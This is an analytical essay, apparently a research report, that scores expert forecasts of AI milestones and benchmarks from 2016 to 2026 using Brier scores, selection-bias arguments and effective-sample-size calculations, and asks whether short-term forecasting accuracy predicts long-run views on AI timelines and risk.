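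**Translation.** The system has to match a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Businesses still employ professional translators, but this is weak evidence that the milestone is unmet, since professionals are better than the people in the question. A blind comparison with untrained bilinguals across many languages and kinds of text would settle it. Of the five open cases, this one looks the most likely to have been met already.

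The Putnam competition milestone requires AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants". MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 students sat the six-hour exam on December 6, 2025. The best score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2.

The company Axiom ran its theorem prover on the problems the same day, with a proctor releasing them as each half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all twelve, eight of them before the exam ended. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Axiom published them, so outsiders can check the mathematics. They have to rely on the company's account of the timing and its claim that no human helped.

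A strict judge could object that the eight problems solved in time are worth at most 80 points, well below the best student's 110. One of the other four took the system 518 minutes, longer than the whole exam. Other systems have come closer. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports a system that solved eleven problems within nine hours, which would equal the best student's score but in one and a half times the time allowed. *LEAP* (2026) reports one that solved all twelve in a combined running time of 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for Axiom's. It did so after the contest, when solutions were already in circulation, so its result is weaker evidence. *LEAP* also reports that Hilbert, an open-source system, solved only four.

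The objection about time matters less because the milestone requires only that a leading lab could build such a system within a year. Axiom says it built its prover in its first few months as a company, and the prover solved eight problems within the exam's time limit and the rest soon afterwards. A far richer lab could very likely close the remaining gap in a year. The milestone therefore counts as met, about 25 years before the middle date that respondents gave in 2016. They gave it only a 10% chance of being met within 15 years.

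The **publishable theorems** milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. Proving a famous conjecture would not be enough, because humans chose the conjecture, and one remarkable paper would not make the achievement routine. The system in *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 80% of a set of graduate-level problems but still struggled at PhD level and beyond. Axiom wrote in January 2026 that contest problems supply the statement to prove, while research involves inventing definitions and building theories, and that the field had not yet reached that stage. Both assessments date from last winter, so they can't establish whether AI meets the milestone in October 2026. Journals also take a long time to referee mathematics, so confirmation may come well after the task becomes feasible.

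### Whether distant tasks fell before near ones

At first, AI reached the milestones in roughly the order the experts had predicted. Levermore judged in early 2023 that AI had reached four of the eight milestones they expected within five and a half years, six of the twenty they expected in six to ten years, and none of the four they expected later, which included the Putnam competition.

The four overdue tasks were StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. If any of them was still unmet in December 2025, then winning the Putnam, which experts had placed 35 years away, was achieved before a task they had placed about five years away. It is quite likely that the public achievements came in this order. It is less clear that the tasks became feasible in this order, because labs may have been able to beat Angry Birds long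 before they could win the Putnam but preferred to work on mathematics.

All four overdue tasks involve games or robots. Levermore noticed in 2023 that progress was faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. If the games are overdue because labs lost interest, the experts may have judged their difficulty correctly. Laundry is better evidence of a real misjudgement, since there is an obvious commercial reason to build useful robots. The experts gave the Putnam task a 5% chance of being achieved in time, and it was. Lack of effort cannot explain that error, which was in the other direction. One such event among 32 forecasts is not a serious mark against the experts. It does show that a forecast date decades away, even for a narrow and well-defined task, did little to rule out an early arrival.

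### The ten-year questions

Half of the 2016 respondents gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, and those forecasts came due in May and June 2026. They are easier to score than the dates because respondents stated a probability for this deadline, so it doesn't have to be estimated from a curve. Levermore left them out in 2023 because they were not due for another three years.

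Nobody seems to have published a rescoring at the ten-year mark. The author counts twelve clear cases out of 32, which are the eleven that Alexander accepted in 2023 plus the Putnam. Someone who takes a strict view of what a system is "given" would remove the Python task and perhaps the sorting task. But the count is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out several tasks that AI may well have achieved since 2023, such as reading a passage aloud like a voice actor, providing telephone banking, and producing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift.

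The definition of "feasible" also means that the count can't be final until the middle of 2027. A task that a lab starts in June 2026 and finishes the following May was feasible in June 2026, so a success next spring could still show that a ten-year forecast was correct.

The two halves of the expert group gave forecasts that imply different numbers of successes. One half gave probabilities, and adding the median ten-year probabilities published by AI Impacts gives an expected total of 12.9, or about 13 tasks. The other half gave years, and their answers imply about 18 tasks by mid-2026, if one follows Levermore in rounding each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents dated. The number of clear successes is one short of the first figure and six short of the second. If the final number is 15 or 16, the first group was too cautious and the second too optimistic, though both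 came from the same population and answered about the same tasks.

### The error of scoring only what has happened

If we compare forecast and actual dates only for the tasks that AI has achieved, even perfect forecasters will look too cautious.

Suppose experts give each of 100 tasks an even chance of falling within ten years, and they are exactly right. Suppose also that a task still standing has the same chance p of falling in every year. Then half the tasks survive ten years, so

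(1 − p)¹⁰ = 1/2

and p is about 6.7%. The share of tasks that have fallen after t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1/2)^(t/10)

After five years this is 1 − 0.71, or 29%. AI achieved all 29 of those tasks before their ten-year dates, taking 2.4 years on average. A scorer who looked only at them would report that AI was arriving 7.6 years earlier than predicted, even though the forecasts contain no error. The comparison leaves out the other 71 tasks, many of which will be late.

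| Years since the forecast | Tasks met, out of 100 | Met before the ten-year date | Share of met tasks that look early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 30 | 88 | 50 | 57% |

The bias shrinks with time but is still there after 30 years. To correct it, every forecast should be scored at one fixed date, including those for tasks that AI still cannot do. These experts would have given each task a 29% chance of being achieved by year five, and AI would have achieved 29 of 100 tasks. If it had achieved 50 by then, the experts really would have been too cautious.

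For fifteen of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success after exactly ten years. Levermore judged that AI had met six of them by early 2023, all ahead of their dates because the ten years had not yet passed. If the chance of success were the same each year, AI would be expected to meet 36% of such tasks in six and a half years, which is between five and six of the fifteen. Respondents expected a slower start, giving most of these tasks only a 10% chance after five years. A straight line from there to 50% at ten years gives 22% at six and a half, or about three tasks. Six successes against an expected three to five suggest that progress was perhaps a little faster than forecast, but they fall far short of showing that the experts were wrong about all six tasks.

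Choosing only the failed forecasts is just as misleading. A critic who cites Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry can make the same respondents look far too optimistic.

Alexander partly avoided the problem when he graded the 2016 forecasts, because he counted overdue tasks as well as early ones. He found six errors in each direction. The problem affects his grading of the 2022 forecasts more. He reports that nine events came earlier than the experts had predicted and none came on time or late. But no forecast could yet have been late, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest middle date the 2022 respondents had given for any task was 2024.

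His evidence still counts against the 2022 respondents when scored at a fixed date. Eight of the nine events came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance by then. Even if respondents had given all 32 tasks a 10% chance, they would have expected only about three successes. Eight is clearly more, although some of those tasks were already complete when the survey went out and several others were achieved together when ChatGPT was released. The 2022 respondents were too cautious, but their error was closer to eight successes against an expected three than to nine against an expected zero.

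## How accurate the early forecasts were

Once each milestone has been judged met or unmet, the early forecasts show skill only if they were more accurate than forecasts made without any knowledge of AI. Levermore ran the fullest test so far and gave the 2016 survey a score of 0.21, which anyone can recalculate by hand from his table of dates.

### Rebuilding the 2016 score

For each task, Levermore lists the median number of years respondents expected before it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. To score the forecasts at 5.5 years, he gave each task the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed. For example, respondents gave translation a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after seven, so he counted it as 10%. Four tasks had not reached their 10% date, and he rounded those up to 10%.

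| Probability counted | Tasks | Came true | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

The total error of 6.80 across 32 tasks averages 0.2125 per task. More than 70% of it comes from six tasks that were counted as having a 10% chance but happened: reconstructing a scene, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining game play, and answering two of the three kinds of question.

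The rounding affects the result. Twenty of the 24 tasks in the top row had passed their 10% date but not their 50% date, so the experts' implied probability for each was somewhere between the two. Treating all twenty as 30%, the midpoint, improves the score to 0.19. This favours the experts, because six of the twenty came true, which is exactly 30%. For thirteen of the twenty, respondents gave 10% after five years and 50% after ten, and a straight line between those points gives only 14% at five and a half years. Using such a line for every task gives a score of 0.22. Levermore's rounding gave the experts a slightly better score than this, although he thought it penalised them unfairly.

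### What the experts had to beat

The table compares these three readings of the experts' answers with some rules that need no knowledge of individual tasks.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Experts, middle forecasts read as 30% | 0.19 |
| Experts, Levermore's rounding | 0.21 |
| Experts, straight lines between their dates | 0.22 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |
| 29% for every task | 0.22 |
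| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |

The experts' forecasts scored better than giving every task a 50% chance, but that rule is easy to beat. Giving every task a 31% chance would have scored as well as they did, though nobody could have known to choose that figure in 2016, since it is the share of tasks that turned out to happen (10 of 32). A fairer comparison uses the average of the experts' own answers. Their straight-line probabilities add up to 9.2 expected successes, or 29% per task. Giving every task a 29% chance, and ignoring everything respondents had said about which tasks were easier, would have scored as well as the straight-line forecasts did.

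The experts therefore did well on the overall pace, expecting about nine successes where Levermore counted ten. There is much less evidence that they knew which tasks would fall first. With Levermore's rounding, Murphy's formula divides the score as follows:

0.212 = 0.018 (calibration error) − 0.021 (discrimination) + 0.215 (uncertainty)

Perfect discrimination would have scored 0.215, so the experts achieved about a tenth of the maximum. Nearly three quarters of their score comes from the poker forecast, the only one at 90%. The rounding slightly understates their discrimination, because none of the four tasks they considered most distant had been achieved by 2023. With the middle forecasts at 30%, discrimination rises to 0.030, still about a seventh of the maximum.

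Levermore tested the pace and the ordering separately. To test the pace, he multiplied or divided all the dates by the same factor.

| Change to the experts' dates | Levermore's score | Score from his table and rounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 in his summary, 0.27 in his text | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.23 |
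| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The experts' own dates score best in both columns. But applying his stated rule to his published table gives smaller penalties than he reported, so his figures must depend on a step he does not describe. With the smaller penalties, the experts' dates score only 0.03 better than timelines 1.5 times longer. Changing the verdict on a single task counted as 10% moves the score by almost as much.

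To test the ordering, he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, and the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. However, he shuffled only once, and the result was worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the experts did, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong, even before allowing for disputed verdicts.

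### Whether 0.21 is a poor score

A Brier score close to 0.25 can also come from a good forecaster who faces hard questions. Someone who correctly gives an event a probability p can expect a squared error of

p × (1 − p)

which is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. No amount of skill improves on this if the outcome really is that uncertain.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers, has defended its record on AI against a critic who called it close to chance, based on a sample of questions where it scored 0.237 (lower is better). On a larger set of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, its community forecast scored 0.207. Metaculus replied that even if its community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, bad luck would give a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Its own weighted forecast, which gives more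 influence to people with good records, scored 0.182.

The platform did better on 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date. On a measure comparable to the Brier score, the community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for treating every possible answer as equally likely. Metaculus calculated these scores itself, and both of its baselines represent complete ignorance. It also averages each forecast over the whole time a question is open, so its scores include forecasts that people updated as the answer became clearer. The 2016 respondents answered only once, so their 0.21 and the community's 0.207 measure rather different things.

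### Errors that cancelled out

The 2016 experts predicted the overall pace well but made large errors within fields. The next table groups the 32 tasks by field and shows how many successes respondents expected in each, calculated from the straight-line probabilities.

| Field | Tasks | Expected successes | Successes by early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
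| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else, including translation, speech, images, music and mathematics | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |
| **All** | **32** | **about 9** | **10** |

The experts expected about two successes in language and code, but there were six, or seven if the school essay is counted. They expected about three in games, but only the poker milestone was met. These errors were in opposite directions, so the total was almost right.

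If experts judge general progress well and only its distribution among fields is hard to foresee, we would expect their errors in different fields to cancel out, and the total would be the better guide to HLMI. But HLMI and FAOL require machines to do everything, including physical work, so their dates depend on the slowest field. An expert who is too cautious about writing and too hopeful about robots can be right on average and still be badly wrong about when machines will master the last field. The robot tasks are the most relevant here, but there were only three, with 0.8 successes expected, so it is no surprise that there were none.

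### Benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

From 2021, forecasters were asked to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on a standard test, or *benchmark*, by a given day. Such questions mostly avoid the problem of deciding what counts as feasible.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind, including one for MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system solved 50.3%. Most of the jump came from Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% just before the deadline.

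A year later the results were more mixed. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. Metaculus and Steinhardt did well on both. Steinhardt's forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, but both results fell well within his range.

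In 2022, Steinhardt noticed that AI experts, including him, were even more pessimistic than the generalist forecasters. He later realised that he had been comparing the generalists' formal forecasts with experts' remarks in hallways. When experts wrote down probabilities, with a small payment for accuracy, they did better than the generalists. He suggests that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than average, and that effort also matters. If effort matters, the AI Impacts surveys are at a disadvantage, because respondents estimate dates for several milestones within a few minutes and have no stake in being right.

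The largest comparison of experts and generalists began in the summer of 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers have selected for high accuracy in past tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

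| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so more. They gave the Olympiad milestone a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%, for squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Early in the tournament, at about the time Minerva reached 50% on MATH, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on scores above 55% in 2024.

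Neither group was generally pessimistic about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines also removed only one-sixtieth as much carbon dioxide from the air as experts expected. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. So poor forecasting in general can't explain the superforecasters' low probabilities for AI.

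However, individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions. The result means that a respectable score on a mixed set of questions is weak evidence of insight. It doesn't show that predicting no change beats an expert on AI, because that rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

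Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they still did not beat the trend. A median smooths out disagreement between forecasters, which can be large. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts to differences between people. The AI Impacts dates are also group forecasts, so they are more comparable to the tournament's medians than to its individual scores.

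### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
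| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

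The median forecast came very close on two of the five benchmarks and missed the others by between 7 and 20 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been far off on all five. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

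Some of this accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The pooled median of 40% was more accurate than either.

Respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They predicted about half the actual revenue, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure. The survey gave them an outdated starting value, since revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct starting value, which is at the high end of the growth rates respondents mentioned, gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting more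 than three times as many Americans to name it as the country's main problem as actually did.

Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, but together with the revenue forecast they suggest that accuracy on benchmarks may not extend even to closely related questions one year ahead.

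AI Digest and AI Impacts surveyed different populations. AI Digest's respondents signed up through a newsletter and posts on X, most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their success in predicting benchmark results is therefore evidence about people who follow AI forecasting closely, and only indirectly about the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed, who expect HLMI in the 2040s.

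### First results from the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts for forecasts every month since 2025, and some can already be partly scored. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

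The forecast error was smaller than the dates suggest. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the best earlier models had each solved one and together solved three. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. That is a real underestimate, but on one small test it does not amount to four years of missed progress.

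In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours and covered most of the growth experts expected in eight months. The experts' forecast could now be right only if progress on the measure nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

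### Which way the errors went

*The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that AI has consistently progressed faster than experts expected for over a decade. The record since 2021 largely supports this, but the earlier record doesn't.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, published probabilities in January 2017 for what AI would achieve that year. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that all his errors overestimated progress. He had given a 70% chance to AI beating humans at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a 60% chance to speech recognition being essentially solved, and neither happened. He scored 0.22 on twelve forecasts, including one he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

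Brundage warns that his errors lean in one direction partly because of how he framed the questions. Several had the form "AI will do at least this well", so progress faster than he expected could not count as an error. He did best when he extrapolated a trend. He used past scores to predict that the best system's median result across dozens of Atari games would be 300–500% of a professional tester's, and it was 434%. However, that system used far more computing power than its predecessors, and the best result with resources similar to theirs was 223%. He did worst when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a research area seemed.

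| Forecasters | When they answered | What the forecasts covered | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 | 32 tasks, scored in 2023 | Too slow on language and code, too fast on games, about right in total |
| Brundage | January 2017 | AI in 2017 | Too fast |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MATH and MMLU in 2022 | Much too slow |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | The same 32 tasks, scored in 2023 | Too slow |
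| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad to 2025 | Too slow, superforecasters most of all |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Benchmarks in 2025 | Two close, two too slow, one too fast |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Late 2025 | Hard programming problems in 2026 | Too slow |

People who follow AI closely have also lowered and then raised their expectations within a short time. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that unusually fast progress had seemed quite plausible that year but had not appeared. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that several models released from late 2025 onwards were well above its author's expectations. A METR employee made forecasts on January 14,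 2026, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) about a month later that those for software already felt "much too conservative". These are forecasters' impressions, not scores of their accuracy, and forecasters may be more inclined to write about being surprised than being right.

The errors depend on the field at least as much as on the year. Forecasters have mostly predicted milestones in language, mathematics and code too late since 2021, and they predicted milestones in games and robotics too early before that. Few of the later questions concern robots, so someone who looked only at those questions might conclude that experts always predict AI progress too late. Moving forecasts earlier would be best supported for distant outcomes that depend mainly on mathematics and code, and has little support for outcomes that depend on physical work.

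### How many separate tests there have been

A single product such as ChatGPT met several milestones at once, so errors in their predicted dates are correlated, and the 32 tasks provide fewer than 32 independent tests of the forecasts.

The effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a forecaster makes n errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

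(s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the errors were independent, the average of m of them would have variance s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, this is 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3) = 32 / 10.3, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | Independent tests that 32 tasks are worth |
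|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Adding more tasks of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, 320 tasks would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent tests, and adding more could never raise that above 1 / 0.3.

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated the forecast errors are across milestones, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that models that score well on one of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to score well on the others, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. But the 2016 errors on language and games went in opposite directions, which suggests that errors in different fields may be nearly unrelated. If the correlation is 0.3 within each of the four fields in the earlier table and zero between them, the 32 tasks are equivalent to about nine independent tests rather than three,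 which is still a small sample for judging a profession.

The near match between nine expected successes and ten actual ones is weaker evidence of accuracy if the tasks' outcomes are correlated. Even if the experts had every probability right, the count would typically vary by about two either way with independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between all tasks, it would typically vary by about seven, so there could easily have been two successes or sixteen. Ten is consistent with a good understanding of the pace of progress, but it would also be unsurprising if the experts' probabilities were well off.

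Some of the experts' errors share a cause, so counting each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence that experts expect AI progress to be too slow. If the tournament's four AI outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, they amount to about two independent tests. The number is probably lower, since two of the outcomes were mathematics contests and all four depended on language models. The underestimates made in 2021 and 2022 also overlap, because the same improvement in language models raised scores on MATH and MMLU and allowed ChatGPT to complete the tasks it did. The panel's miss in late 2025 is at least partly new evidence.

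Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with systematic records of each forecaster's accuracy. Asking more questions in any one year would add little evidence, but repeating the tournaments over many years would add more because each period brings new developments. Questions on robotics and on the use of AI in the economy would also add more, since the record is thinnest there.

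## Whether a good early record shows which experts to believe

An early record helps readers choose between experts only if those who did better on early milestones also predict distant outcomes better. Until those outcomes are known, researchers can only check whether forecasters who were accurate on early questions hold different long-run views from those who weren't. If the accurate forecasters clearly favoured one view, that would be some reason to favour it too.

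### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to look for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. After 38 questions had resolved, it sorted the participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared the quartiles' median estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates are most credible.

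These were estimates of risk, not dates for HLMI, and people who agree about when it will arrive can disagree about how dangerous it will be. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, compared 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely with 11 who were seriously worried about one. The typical sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the typical worried participant gave 88%. Yet their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 100. An estimate of risk depends on when AI systems arrive, whether they will have dangerous goals and how well society will respond. The tournament's result is therefore weak evidence about whether accurate forecasters expect HLMI earlier or later than others do.

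The result also depends on which questions count towards accuracy. Experts beat superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, though not across all 38 questions. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert in the tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Someone who scored only the AI questions might therefore conclude that the early record favours the group more worried about AI.

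That would be a weak inference. All four outcomes showed faster progress than most participants expected, so anyone who expected fast progress, for good reasons or bad, would have scored well on all four. The same expectation could also make a person more worried about extinction. The more accurate participants would then tend to be more worried, even if their judgement about extinction was no better than anyone else's. To separate skill from a lucky general outlook, researchers would also need questions on which AI progress turned out slower than expected.

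### People who expect HLMI by 2030

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because it asked respondents when they expected HLMI. Epoch AI reports that people who expected it by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores across the five benchmarks, where higher is better, were −0.014 for those who expected HLMI by 2030 and +0.059 for those who expected it later. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39) and was small compared with the range of individual accuracy scores, about −6 to 2.

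A difference of 0.073 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the early camp to a lead of about 0.24 for the later one. The two camps may have nearly tied partly because bold forecasts helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

Since 90% of respondents to this survey expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. So the comparison can't show whether people who expect HLMI in 2035 forecast better than those who expect it in 2080, which is closer to the disagreement among conference authors.

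### What a correlation of zero proves

A real link between skill and long-run views can be hard to see when researchers measure skill badly. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. Luck is unrelated to views about the year 2100, so the more it affects scores, the weaker the observed correlation between scores and those views.

Statisticians call the dependable part of a score its *reliability*. Suppose the same people answered a second set of 38 similar questions. If the correlation between their first and second scores were 0.25, the reliability would be 0.25. Assuming that the long-run views themselves are measured without error, the correlation researchers should expect to observe is

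observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would be 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2, so a fairly strong link would look weak.

The next table shows how well a sample of 169 people could detect a true correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level. The last column gives the strongest true correlation compatible with an observed correlation of zero. The reliabilities are illustrative.

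| Reliability of the accuracy score | Correlation researchers should expect to see | Chance of a significant result | Strongest true link compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 37% | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 74% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.21 |

If the reliability was 0.25, the tournament had about a three in four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. A reader who began with even odds that such a correlation existed, and who considers only that the result wasn't significant, should now be about 79% confident that it doesn't exist. If the reliability was 0.10, that confidence should be only 60%. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong link between accuracy and one particular view of risk, but it can't rule out a modest one.

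These figures assume that all 169 people are analysed together. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Within either group alone, the chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.2 falls below half. Analysing each group separately is reasonable because their views differ for many reasons besides accuracy.

Asking more questions would make the score more reliable. If its reliability is 0.25, another 38 questions of the same kind would raise it to 0.40, and would raise the chance of detecting the link to a little over 90%. A score based only on the four AI questions would have a reliability of about 0.03 if people's results on those were no more consistent than on the rest. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

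The participants were also unusually capable. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, while the most and least accurate tournament groups were only 0.18 apart. A link between skill and long-run views could therefore be clear across the whole population but very weak among people who are all fairly skilled.

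Finally, a correlation measures whether accurate people lean in one direction, not whether they are closer to the truth. If the true risk of some disaster is 2%, the best forecasters might all say between 1% and 4%, while half of the worst say 0.01% and the other half say 30%. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk could then be zero, even though the best forecasters are much better judges, because the others err on both sides. Comparing how widely people disagree within each accuracy quartile would be a better test of whether accurate people are closer to the truth. If the most accurate quartile disagreed much less than the others, that would suggest its members knew something, though they could also all share the same mistake.

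Whatever explains the zero, keeping only the tournament's most accurate participants would not have produced a clearly higher or lower estimate of risk. Experts with better early records may still be better judges of distant questions, but the tournament's results don't yet show this.

### Why early questions may not separate the camps

Even a perfect measure of accuracy can't show which side of a long-run disagreement to believe if both sides expected the same things in the short run. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. They have similar expectations about benchmarks but disagree about how much progress towards HLMI a high score indicates, so scoring their forecasts on more benchmarks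 can't settle the disagreement.

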